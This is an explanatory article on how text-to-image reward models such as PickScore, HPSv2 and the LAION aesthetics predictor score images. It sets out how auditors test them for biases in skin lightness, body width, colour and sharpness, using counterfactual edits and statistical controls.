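# What text-to-image reward models score highly, and how to test them for bias

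## Image scorers and what counts as a bias

An image scorer, or image reward model, takes an image, usually with the prompt (the written description used to generate it), and returns a single number. People use that number as a measure of the image's quality, or of how much viewers would like it. Researchers developed scorers to grade the output of text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and GPT-Image-2, which turn prompts into pictures. The score often depends on features its makers didn't intend it to reflect, such as a colour, a pretty face or lettering in the picture. Whether this is a bias depends on what the score is supposed to measure, which differs between scorers more than their similar uses suggest.

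### Why a model grades another model's pictures

Most text-to-image models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, and the quality varies. People can sort the good pictures from the bad, but this is slow and expensive. Before scorers, the standard automatic measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones. It does not take the prompts into account and cannot grade a single picture. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) generated images from nine models for 100 everyday captions and found that this distance correlated with human judgement at −0.900, while their own scorer, PickScore, correlated at 0.917.

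Developers use scores at several stages. The makers of Stable Diffusion used an aesthetic predictor, a scorer that rates the image alone, to help clean their training data, as Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) report in *Human Preference Score v2*. In best-of-n selection, a scorer chooses among finished images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, took the top-scoring image out of 64 for each prompt, and human judges preferred it to the ordinary output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 73% of comparisons. Benchmarks average a score over a fixed list of prompts, and the list used by Wu and colleagues has 3,200. In training, the score serves as the reward, and developers adjust the generator's weights so that its pictures score higher. Noise optimization, a variant that needs less compute, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the starting noise.

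Public leaderboards such as LMArena rank models by human votes, without using a scorer. Visitors enter a prompt, see one picture from each of two models and vote, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*). Most scorers learn from the same kind of evidence, so a taste common among voters can influence both the leaderboards and the scorers.

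### Three designs

The oldest design rests on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other does the same for a text. Training on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. The similarity of an image vector v and a text vector c is the cosine of the angle between them:

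cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) turned this into a metric by multiplying the cosine by 2.5 and setting negative values to zero. The cosines they saw ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor stretches the scale to roughly 0 to 1, and a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. They meant the metric for grading captions of photographs, but others used it to grade images generated from captions.

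PickScore and HPSv2, Wu and colleagues' scorer, keep CLIP's two networks but change their weights by training them further on human choices between generated images. CLIP is then the base model, and the result is a preference scorer. In this design, the image network does not receive the prompt. HPSv2 shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and condenses it to 1,024 numbers before comparing it with the text, so any detail lost in the process cannot affect the score.

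An aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, as a linear function of CLIP's image vector. It gives a dim, grey photograph the same score whether or not the user asked for a dim image. Aesthetic predictors can therefore measure visual appeal (how attractive the picture looks) but not faithfulness (how closely the picture matches the prompt).

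In the third design, one network processes the image and prompt together, so what matters in the picture can depend on the words. HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) passes both through a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and a small added network converts the result into a score. VQAScore needs no added network. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) ask a model trained to answer questions about pictures whether the image shows the prompt text, yes or no. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".

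Two common scorers, ImageReward and MPS, have designs between CLIP's separate networks and a full vision-language model. ImageReward extracts image and text features with an older model, BLIP, and combines them through cross-attention, in which each part of one input weights the parts of another. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MPS, which adds cross-attention to CLIP. MPS also takes as input the aspect to grade, such as aesthetics or detail, and masks the prompt words that have little to do with that aspect.

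### From choices to scores

Raters seldom produce scores. They pick one image of two, or rank a handful, and a formula connects those choices to a number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if images A and B have scores sA and sB, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring image an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scorer to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(winner beats loser) over all pairs. The papers on PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS describe their objective as a divergence between predicted and observed preferences, but Ma and colleagues show in their supplement that the two objectives are equivalent when the rater makes a clear choice. (They subtract the two scores in the wrong order where they abbreviate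 the probability as a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), but their final formula is right.) HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score and averages the formula over the possible scores of both images, to allow for raters who disagree.

Wu and colleagues show two pictures for the prompt "A fantasy illustration of a cat standing on a rooftop", which HPSv2 scores at 29.93 and 29.39. The gap of 0.54 is small relative to the scores, but it corresponds to a 63% chance that a rater prefers the first picture. HPSv2's published score is the cosine times 100, while its training formula divides the cosine by a learned constant, so the 63% is exact only if that constant is 1/100. An auditor who put the raw cosine gap of 0.0054 into the formula without dividing it by the constant would get about 50%, as if the pictures had scored the same.

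The formula uses only the difference between two scores, and the images in each training pair for these scorers share a prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every image made from one prompt would change no predicted choice. So the training objective does not determine how scores under different prompts should compare, which matters for any test that keeps the image fixed and changes the words. CLIPScore and VQAScore are not trained on raters' choices, and a gap between two of their scores cannot be read directly as a share of raters.

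### What the raters had to decide

A preference scorer estimates the answer to whatever question its raters faced. The table sets the questions beside the base models and the data.

| Scorer | Base model | Training data | What raters had to do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million image–caption pairs from the web | No raters | Hessel and colleagues |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | CLIP-L, image vector only | Ratings of photographs (AVA) and of generated images (Simulacra) | Rate single images | Wu and colleagues |
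| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 user prompts | Rate prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of a web app | Pick the image they personally prefer, or declare a tie | Kirstain and colleagues |
| MPS | CLIP-H with cross-attention | 918,315 pairs, including those for testing | Score aesthetics, detail, alignment and overall quality separately | Zhang and colleagues |
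| HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | For HPSv2, 798,090 choices, including those for testing | Rank by aesthetic appeal, weighing alignment and image quality | Wu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.5 million pairs from several sources | Pick the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and more | Ma and colleagues |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 665,000 public examples of questions about images | No preference raters | Lin and colleagues |

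Annotation instructions differ in how much they leave to personal taste. Pick-a-Pic, the web app that collected PickScore's training data, used the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer", which left the choice entirely to taste. The guidelines for HPD, the dataset used to train HPSv2, combined personal and universal aesthetic appeal with image quality and prompt alignment. Annotators were to rank an attractive, clean image above a blurred or distorted one even if the second fit the prompt better, and to use alignment only to decide between images of similar appeal.

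Xu and colleagues gave ImageReward's raters the most sober instructions, but still told them that fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh alignment with the prompt. An image deserved the top fidelity mark if it was both free of errors and beautiful, so fidelity scores partly reflected appeal. Mannering and colleagues compared question wordings using faces, and found that asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the advantage of attractive faces but did not remove it.

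The HPSv3 score blends answers to several questions, in proportions that reflect how much data was available for each. Ma and colleagues told their own raters not to consider only how well the image matched the text. They then added 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward, 250,000 from the HPSv2 data and 150,000 choices by Midjourney users. They also used another scorer, an aesthetic predictor, to select roughly 58,000 training photographs from about five million.

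A scorer can predict raters' answers to one question well and their answers to another poorly, even for the same images. Zhang and colleagues compared raters' verdicts on separate questions about the same pairs of images. CLIP similarity matched the verdicts on alignment 83% of the time and the overall verdicts 64% of the time. The LAION predictor matched the verdicts on aesthetics 83% of the time and the overall verdicts 63% of the time.

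All the scorers in the table still appear in research from 2026. Mannering and colleagues count ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS among the widely used ones and also test HPSv3. Abdel Magid and colleagues audit HPSv2, VQAScore, CLIP, the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward as current tools. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained recent generators with PickScore and HPSv3 as rewards, which is the clearest sign that scorers from the table are still used in training. They compared these rewards with a newer kind, in which a general vision-language model answers a checklist of yes/no questions drawn from the prompt. (They give HPSv3's base model as Qwen2.5-VL, but the HPSv3 paper names the earlier Qwen2-VL.)

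### Bias relative to a target

From here on, a bias is a systematic change in the score in response to a property that the prompt does not request and that the scorer is not supposed to measure. This definition depends on what the scorer is supposed to measure, which could be the raters' taste, what the generator's current user wants, or how well the image matches the prompt.

The same response to clean drawing can count as a bias or not, depending on whether the scorer is judged against the raters' taste, the prompt or the present user's needs. The rater guidance that Wu and colleagues wrote includes an example with the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One image shows a well-drawn cat with elf ears where the horns should be. The other is blurred, with structural faults and repeated parts. The guidance tells raters to put the elf-eared cat first. Suppose that 80% of raters do so,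 that the blurred picture does have the horns, and that a scorer gives the elf-eared cat an 80% chance of winning. The scorer has no bias on this pair relative to the raters' taste, because it predicts their choices exactly. It has a large bias relative to the prompt, because a judge of faithfulness alone would never pick the cat without horns. The score is useful to a user who wants a pleasant picture of a cat, but not to an illustrator who needs a horned cat to trace.

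Raters' taste is a difficult target because it is an average over people who disagree. Wu and colleagues report that two raters agreed on 78% of pairs in the HPSv2 test data and on only 65% in ImageReward's. The average also depends on who the raters are, which for HPSv2 was 57 contractors. If most raters favour light skin or slim faces, a scorer that reproduces that preference is accurate by this standard. Few auditors accept that for race and gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues judge scorers as measures of image quality, so they count a consistent gap between images that differ mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender against the scorer, whatever raters would have chosen.

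The present user's wish is harder to observe, because the prompt states only part of it. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess which images Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. The guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (ties earned partial credit) and 70.5% for PickScore. The guessers did not know what each user had in mind, and PickScore's only inputs were the prompt and the images. One response is to model users individually. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personalized rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices and tests the predictions on 50 unseen pairs per user. When the target is the present user's wish, favouring saturated colour can be correct for one user and a bias for another.

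Faithfulness to the prompt is the easiest target to state and the narrowest. A scorer that measured only faithfulness would give equal scores to all images that satisfy the prompt, including ugly ones. That standard suits VQAScore's purpose, but under it PickScore would count as biased for reflecting the judgments its raters were asked to make. Auditors therefore have to state their target before reporting a bias, and a finding under one target does not carry over to another without argument.

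### A biased score and a generator trained against it

Training a generator to raise a score can cause failures that are weak evidence of how the scorer treats ordinary pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues list failures that others have reported: high-scoring images that ignore the prompt, different starting noise that produces the same image, and generators that lose abilities such as counting objects. Training can push a generator towards pictures unlike any that the raters compared, so the scorer has to extrapolate. The outcome also depends on the generator, the training method and the number of steps.

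Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps using only HPSv3's score as the reward. That score rose by 33%, while faithfulness to the prompt, measured by their checklist, fell by about 14%. This generator's scores rose at the expense of faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't show that HPSv3 gives the more faithful of two ordinary pictures a lower score. Testing that requires scoring pairs of fixed images.

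Abdel Magid and colleagues separate the effects of optimization from the scorer's own preferences. In one half of the study, they optimize the starting noise against each scorer. As a control, they repeat the procedure with a reward that is not learned from data and favours fine, high-frequency detail, which gives an estimate of what optimization does on its own. In the other half, they score existing sets of images that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. Because this half involves no image generation, they can attribute a gap in scores to the scorer rather than to optimization.

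Best-of-n selection is closer to this second kind of evidence. The generator makes the same candidates whether or not they are scored, so a difference between the winners and the average candidate comes from the scorer's ranking. However, this only shows how the scorer ranks the range of pictures that the generator produces.

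## Designing a controlled test of a scorer

To test whether a scorer responds to a property, an auditor changes only that property in an image and compares the scores of the two versions, called a counterfactual pair. Most edits have side effects. Lightening a face can leave a visible edge around it, and asking a generator for an older face can also change the pose and lighting. The auditor therefore also has to find out how much of the score change comes from these side effects. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested four scorers for a preference about skin lightness and got different results on photographs and on generated faces.

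### The steps of a test

The auditor starts by defining the property precisely enough to measure it. "Skin tone" can mean the lightness of the skin pixels or everything viewers read as race, including hair and face shape. Xu chose lightness, so the results do not show how the scorers treat race.

A test should apply the edit at several strengths and, where possible, in both directions. Plotting the change in score against the strength of the edit gives a dose-response curve. The curve falls steadily as the skin gets lighter if the scorer gives higher scores to dark skin, but it peaks at the original image if the scorer penalizes any tampering. A test with only one edited version can't distinguish between these two cases.

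Every version of an image needs the same prompt, because a preference scorer's values are not comparable across prompts, as Wu and colleagues warn in their code repository, *HPS v2* (2023). If the prompt mentions the property being tested, the test measures faithfulness to the prompt as well as bias. Xu used "a photo" throughout. Mannering and colleagues repeated their test of facial attributes with an empty prompt, a constant one ("a photo of a face"), a template based on the edited attribute, and a caption that a language model wrote for each image. ImageReward's preference for attractive faces disappeared with the model-written captions, so testing with only one prompt could have led to the wrong conclusion.

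The comparison then takes place within each image. If s_i(d) is the score of image i after an edit of strength d, the quantity of interest is

Δ_i(d) = s_i(d) − s_i(0)

Suppose one portrait scores 5.0 and another 6.0, and lightening the skin lowers each score by 0.1. The raw scores differ by one point for reasons unrelated to skin, but Δ is −0.1 for both portraits.

To judge whether an average Δ could be due to chance, the auditor can use a bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of base images at random, with repeats allowed, recomputing the average, and doing this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages form a confidence interval. The sampling has to treat each base image, or each person, as one unit. In Xu's pilot study of athletes, 311 video frames showed only 62 people, and effects of body shape on PickScore and ImageReward that looked significant across frames disappeared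 once Xu averaged each person's frames.

Finally, the auditor converts the result into a measure of its practical effect. For a preference scorer, this can be the share of raters expected to prefer one version over the other. For a scorer that filters training data, it can be the share of images that the edit pushes below the cutoff. For best-of-n selection, it is how much the property differs between the average candidate and the winner.

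### Five ways to vary a property

Auditors have used five main designs, which differ in how much they keep constant.

| Design | What stays the same | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel edit | All pixels outside the edited region | Realism, through visible edges or clipped colours |
| Edit in a generator's latent space | Identity and layout, approximately | Related features and image quality |
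| Regeneration with one prompt word changed | The other words and the starting noise | Composition, pose and lighting |
| Ready-made matched set | Whatever its makers matched | Whatever they did not match |
| Correlation over an existing collection | Nothing, apart from statistical adjustments | Anything that tends to accompany the property |

Pixel edits give the tightest control, but they only work for properties an auditor can express as a rule about pixels, such as lightness or sharpness, and no simple rule makes a face look older.

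For such properties, an auditor can edit an image's latent representation, the list of numbers from which a generator builds the picture. Mannering and colleagues used a Diffusion Autoencoder, which encodes a photograph in this form and decodes it again. They took 100 celebrity portraits, altered each of 40 facial attributes at four random strengths, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. Uneven training data could make the autoencoder better at some edits than at others, and a scorer might then give cleaner edits higher scores, so they also checked their main result on unedited photographs. They measured the correlation between edit strength and score, which captures only straight-line trends and would be near zero for a scorer that penalized changes in both directions equally.

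A check developed for text reward models would also suit latent edits. In *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, then rewrites the result to change it back. If the rewrites altered nothing else, the scores would return to their original distribution, so any remaining gap reveals side effects. Comparing the once-rewritten text with the twice-rewritten text, instead of with the original, removes much of this problem because both have been through the rewriter.

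Changing a word in the prompt and generating a new image takes the least effort but gives much weaker control. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) examined a related method, editing an existing image through its prompt, and found that success depended heavily on the wording and that the edits changed attributes they should have left alone. Xu used the image generator SDXL to make 54 portraits, one for each combination of three scenes, three random seeds, and six skin tones. The skin-tone words in the prompts followed the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from very light to very dark. The scores showed no significant trend across skin tones, because other differences between the portraits obscured any effect.

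An auditor can use existing matched sets instead of making pairs. Abdel Magid and colleagues took their race and gender sets from CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. They fitted a regression of the score on race, gender and the combination of the two. They also ranked the versions within each matched group, which picks up a consistent order even when the score gaps are small. Because these sets vary all the visible cues to race together, they suit a question about perceived race but can't show which cue the scorer responds to.

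A scorer can also be tested by looking for correlations in existing collections of unedited images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor this way in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. By Xu's account, they scored about 1.2 billion images from the LAION-Aesthetics dataset, 249,000 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,000 from WikiArt, and examined what a common cutoff of 6.5 removes. Unlike tests on edited portraits, this design shows what happens to the images people actually filter, but its results can be confounded. In the athlete pilot, the LAION predictor's scores fell by 0.067 for each unit of a body-shape measure. After Xu adjusted for height, sex and type of sport, the drop shrank to 0.024 and was no longer significant.

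### How Xu tested skin lightness

Xu started from 210 photographs in FairFace, a dataset of real faces, and the 54 SDXL portraits. CIELAB, a colour system, separates lightness (L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) from two colour channels, a* and b*. Xu shifted L* by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 or +15 across the skin, blended the edges, and left the rest of each image untouched. This produced 1,470 real and 378 synthetic images. The 1,470 real faces mentioned in the paper's abstract are 210 faces in seven versions each. The LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 then scored every version.

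To check that the edit did its job, Xu measured skin lightness with the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. Each one-unit increase in L* raised the angle by an average of 2.05 degrees on the real faces and 3.35 degrees on the synthetic ones. In both sets, the angle rose steadily with the dose about 98% of the time.

Two numbers summarize each dose-response curve. The fidelity index is the size of the penalty on both sides of the original, and the asymmetry is whatever preference remains for one direction. Xu defines both in words only. For the strongest edits, formulas that fit the description are

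fidelity index = −½ [Δ(+15) + Δ(−15)]

asymmetry = Δ(+15) − Δ(−15)

If darkening a face lowers its score by 0.10 points and lightening it lowers the score by 0.06, the fidelity index is 0.08 and the asymmetry is +0.04, a slight preference for lighter skin. "Fidelity" here means closeness to the original pixels, not to the prompt. When the index is positive and the asymmetry is small, the scores form an upside-down U, which Xu calls a fidelity preference. A straight line fitted to such a curve can slope either way, depending on which doses the auditor includes.

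One of the four safeguards Xu added is a placebo edit, which applies the same lightness shift to everything except the skin. If a scorer responds to skin, the placebo should change its score less than the original edit does.

Another is an artefact covariate, a measure of the damage that the edit does. Xu fitted

score = α + β × property + γ × artefact

with a separate α for each base image, so that β captures the effect of the property and γ the effect of the damage. For skin, the artefact is the share of pixels that the shift pushes outside the range of displayable colours. That share was zero at every dose, so the skin results needed no correction.

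The third safeguard is a random baseline for best-of-n selection. Xu picked the top-scoring image from pools of four candidates and measured how far its ITA drifted. A pool with more dark versions than light ones would produce some drift even with an unbiased scorer, so Xu subtracted the drift produced by picking a candidate at random.

The last is a correction for multiple tests. Xu's main analysis involved 36 significance tests, and with a 5% error rate for each, about 1.8 would be significant by chance if no effects existed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m. In a separate set of 24 tests, the p-value for ImageReward's fidelity index on synthetic faces was the 15th smallest, at 0.034. This was above its limit of 0.05 × 15/24,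 or 0.031, so the result was no longer significant. Of the 36 main results, 22 were significant before the correction and 20 after it.

A correction can't help if the auditor chooses which comparison to test after looking at the data. FairFace labels seven racial groups, which allow 21 pairwise comparisons. For the LAION predictor's asymmetry, the most different pair, East Asian and Indian faces, gave a p-value of 0.014. Xu then shuffled the group labels many times to measure how much groups differ by chance, and the observed spread was not unusually large. (The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.422 for this test, but its table lists 0.422 for the fidelity index and 0.155 for asymmetry.) Only HPSv2's differences between groups remained significant, though with about 30 faces per group, the test could have missed modest differences elsewhere.

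### Photographs and generated faces give different answers

Each cell in the table gives the result on synthetic faces, then on real ones. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction.

| Scorer | Fidelity index | Asymmetry | Best-of-4 drift in ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.005 → +0.074* | −0.211* → +0.032* | −26.1°* → +0.2° |
| PickScore | +0.256* → +0.088* | −0.051 → −0.008 | −5.2°* → −3.2°* |
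| HPSv2 | +0.0013* → −0.0008* | −0.0027* → +0.0022* | −14.3°* → +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | −0.019 → +0.012 | +0.014 → +0.016 | −0.2° → −1.3° |

On synthetic faces, the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin. Its asymmetry was −0.211, and choosing the best of four images shifted skin tone by −26.1 degrees, about one Fitzpatrick level. On real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, a much smaller preference in the opposite direction. The shift was only +0.2 degrees, with a confidence interval of −2.3 to +2.6 degrees, which rules out a shift close to the synthetic one. An auditor who tested only generated portraits would have reported a large bias that does not appear on real faces.

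Xu is careful not to call this a general reversal. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scorer and measure were significant in both sets with opposite signs: the LAION predictor's asymmetry and all three HPSv2 results. PickScore kept the same sign on every measure. Even its smaller drift may be partly an effect of the units, because the same L* shift changes ITA more on synthetic faces. Dividing each drift by the corresponding slope gives about 1.6 units of L* in both sets. (Xu counts four combinations as non-significant in both sets and two as losing significance. After the correction there are indeed four of the former, but only one of the latter, and the LAION predictor's fidelity index became significant on real faces.)

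Xu's explanation for the LAION result is less convincing than the result itself. Xu attributes the synthetic effect to changes in composition and lighting when SDXL renders different skin tones. Such changes would distort a comparison between separately generated portraits, but the asymmetry comes from edited copies of the same portrait, which differ only in the shift. It seems more likely that SDXL's portraits differ from the photographs in some way that makes this scorer rate darker skin higher, perhaps because the faces start out too bright. The 54 portraits also share three scenes, so they are less independent than the bootstrap assumes.

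The safest choice is to test a scorer on the kind of image it will grade. Real faces are the better guide for the LAION predictor when it filters photographs from the web, but someone who uses PickScore to choose among SDXL outputs needs to know how it scores SDXL outputs. Mannering and colleagues also say that most preference scorers were trained on generated images, so photographs are unlike their training data. They name HPSv3 as the only exception among the scorers they tested, but the HPSv2 dataset also contains 28,272 photographs, roughly 7% of its images.

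On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore mainly lowered the score when the image was edited, whether the edit lightened or darkened the skin. The placebo edit, which shifted the lightness of everything except the skin, produced a penalty 0.81 times as large as the skin edit for the LAION predictor (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times as large for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). Neither ratio differs significantly from 1, so the penalty does not depend on the altered pixels being skin. Its size does depend on the kind of edit, and not every edit lowers the score, since PickScore rewarded strong blur.

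The placebo darkens the surroundings, which makes the skin relatively lighter, so both edits change the contrast between the face and its background. Scores may fall because of that change rather than because of altered pixels in general. Shifting the lightness of the whole image would help separate the two explanations.

### Why the body-width test failed

Xu applied the same method to body width, using 54 full-body SDXL images. The edit stretched or squeezed the torso to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original width and tapered off towards the head and legs. The results at first looked clearer than those for skin. The LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all gave their highest scores near the original width, with fidelity indices of +0.110, +0.078 and +0.040 respectively. None showed a significant preference for wider or narrower bodies.

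Warping a torso also distorts the picture, so the lower scores for narrower and wider torsos are weak evidence of a preference about bodies. Xu's artefact covariate measured the distortion as the largest sideways displacement of any pixel divided by the image width. It was zero for the original and rose on both sides, to a median of 0.149 at the narrowest setting and 0.099 at the widest. More distorted pictures got lower scores from all four scorers. After the regression controlled for distortion, width had a significant effect only on PickScore. The lower scores on both sides are what one would expect if distortion reduced scores and body width had no effect.

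Xu also reports that scores correlated with the distortion (−0.396) but not with the measured width of the silhouette (+0.004). The second figure is weak evidence that body width does not affect the score, because the width measure hardly responded to the edit. The known stretch factor explained only about 2% of the measure's variation. A measure that does not track body width would show no correlation with the score even if the score depended heavily on body width.

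From the contrast between skin and body, Xu derives three conditions that a property must meet before pixel edits can measure a bias:

- The auditor can change the property without disturbing the composition, the pose or the background.
- The edit is reversible and leaves few artefacts that rise and fall with the property.
- A continuous measurement tracks the property as the edit gets stronger.

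Skin lightness meets all three conditions, while body width meets none. If a property fails any condition, Xu treats the result only as a stress test, which shows how a scorer reacts to a kind of distortion.

The conditions are useful because an auditor can check them before scoring any images. Hairstyle, for example, fails because replacing hair means inventing new pixels for the hair and for whatever it used to cover. The conditions apply only to pixel edits, so a property that fails them may still suit another design. For body width, Xu proposes photographing people with different builds in the same clothes and pose, with the same background and camera. That removes the warping, but the people will also differ in ways other than build.

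### Comparing effect sizes across scorers

Xu relies on mismatched units to conclude from HPSv2's very small fidelity index and asymmetry that it is practically insensitive to skin lightness.

Kirstain and colleagues define PickScore as the cosine multiplied by a learned factor close to 100, so the difference between two PickScores can go directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. HPSv2's benchmark scores are on nearly the same scale, but its released scoring script prints the plain cosine, whereas PickScore's released code applies the factor before it returns a score. For example, a portrait that Mannering and colleagues scored with several models received 20.52 from PickScore and 0.30 from HPSv2.1.

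The HPSv2 figures in Xu's paper fit the plain cosine better than the benchmark scale. Even heavy blur changed the score by only about 0.013. The averages of different generators run from about 23.5 to 27.9 on the benchmark scale, so a change of 0.013 on that scale would mean that heavy blur barely affects HPSv2's score, which is hard to believe.

HPSv2's asymmetry of +0.0022 on real faces therefore corresponds to about +0.22 on the scale that predicts preferences. The formula then gives

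1 / (1 + exp(−0.22)) ≈ 0.555

HPSv2 predicts that about 55% of raters would prefer the lighter copy of a face to the darker one, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 57%. PickScore's asymmetry of −0.008 needs no rescaling and gives 49.8%. So HPSv2's asymmetry, which looks smaller than PickScore's in the table, is more than 25 times as large on the same scale. These figures assume that HPSv2's learned scale is 100 and that the asymmetry is the full difference between the lightest and darkest copies. If Xu's calculation halves that difference, HPSv2's prediction rises to about 61%.

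An effect of 0.22 is small for a single pair of images but large enough to matter in a benchmark. On the leaderboard in *HPS v2*, SDXL Base 0.9 leads Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 0.78 points on average and by only 0.02 on prompts for photographs.

The conversion changes several of Xu's other interpretations. HPSv2's fidelity index on real faces becomes −0.08, about the same size as PickScore's +0.088 but with the opposite sign, so HPSv2 slightly favours altered images while PickScore penalizes them. In the body-width test, HPSv2's index becomes +0.19, more than twice PickScore's, although Xu treats the curve as flat. Xu also gives little weight to the reversals in HPSv2's fidelity index and asymmetry because the values are tiny. On the preference scale, the asymmetry goes from −0.27 on synthetic faces to +0.22 on real ones, which strengthens Xu's main argument that results from synthetic faces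 may not carry over. This asymmetry also makes HPSv2's drift of +4.3 degrees towards lighter skin less puzzling. It remains unclear whether the preference is specific to skin, because Xu's placebo comparison covers the fidelity index but not the asymmetry.

The LAION predictor needs a different unit because it learned from ratings of single images, so a gap between two of its scores does not translate into a share of raters. Xu's remark that HPSv2's fidelity index is about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's therefore compares numbers with no common unit. Abdel Magid and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling each scorer's values within each dataset to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An auditor can then compare any two scorers on the same images, but the size of an effect depends on the image set. The same raw gap looks larger among similar portraits than in a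 varied collection.

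## Testing colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness

Direct tests support only part of many researchers' assumption that image scorers favour saturated, high-contrast, crisp pictures. In a small test on photographs, most scores rose with saturation, but PickScore and HPSv2 scored blurred photographs of faces higher than the sharp originals. The assumption appears in *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the superficial features that a generator may exploit to raise its score.

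### How to make the edits

These properties suit pixel edits because a simple rule can change each of them. One formula covers four of them:

edited pixel = R + k × (original pixel − R)

R is the matching pixel in a reference image that lacks the property, and k is the dose. At k = 1 the picture is unchanged. Smaller values move it towards the reference, and larger values move it away.

| Property | Reference image | k below 1 | k above 1 |
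|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A grey version of the picture | Paler colours | More vivid colours |
| Contrast | Uniform grey of average brightness | Flatter | Starker |
| Brightness | Black | Darker | Brighter |
| Sharpness | A blurred copy | Softer | Crisper |

Doses of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 give a dose-response curve with two points on each side of the original. Noise can be tested only by adding random values to the pixels, because removing the noise already in a photograph also blurs it.

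Strong doses can push pixels outside the displayable range. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 has a grey value of about 124. A saturation dose of 1.5 turns it into 238, 88 and 13. A dose of 2 would raise the red value to 276, but the software cuts it off at the maximum of 255, which also shifts the hue. The share of pixels cut off can serve as the artefact covariate.

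The contrast and colour edits also overlap, because raising the contrast of the three colour channels widens the gaps between them and makes the colours more vivid. The auditor can avoid this by working in CIELAB, stretching L* to change contrast and a* and b* to change saturation.

The base images should range from pale to vivid, since a dose of 1.5 may improve a faded photograph and spoil a garish one. The prompt should not mention or imply colour, light or focus. "A foggy morning", for example, implies low contrast. If the scorer is meant to match the raters' taste, the auditor should also show some of the pairs to people. The scorer is then biased towards vivid copies only if it favours them more strongly than people do.

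### What survives resizing

Most scorers shrink a picture before scoring it, which limits how sharpness can affect their scores. HPSv2 reduces every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a web page about an image generator from the company Krea, criticizes CLIP-based scorers in general for working at this size.

For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each side shrinks by a factor of about 4.6, so each pixel that reaches the scorer blends about 21 original ones. Stripes cannot survive if they repeat more often than every two pixels of the small image, or about nine pixels of the original. Skin pores, single hairs and film grain mostly disappear, while colour, brightness and overall contrast barely change.

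The same blur is a much weaker edit on a large picture than on a small one, because shrinking a picture to the scorer's input size shrinks the blur too. If the input is 224 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation (σ) of 3 pixels stays at σ = 3 in a picture of that width, but falls to about σ = 0.7 in one 1,024 pixels wide. Random noise in the larger picture weakens by a similar factor, because averaging 21 independent pixel values divides their spread by about 4.6. Auditors should report blur relative to the scorer's input size, or results on pictures of different sizes will not be comparable.

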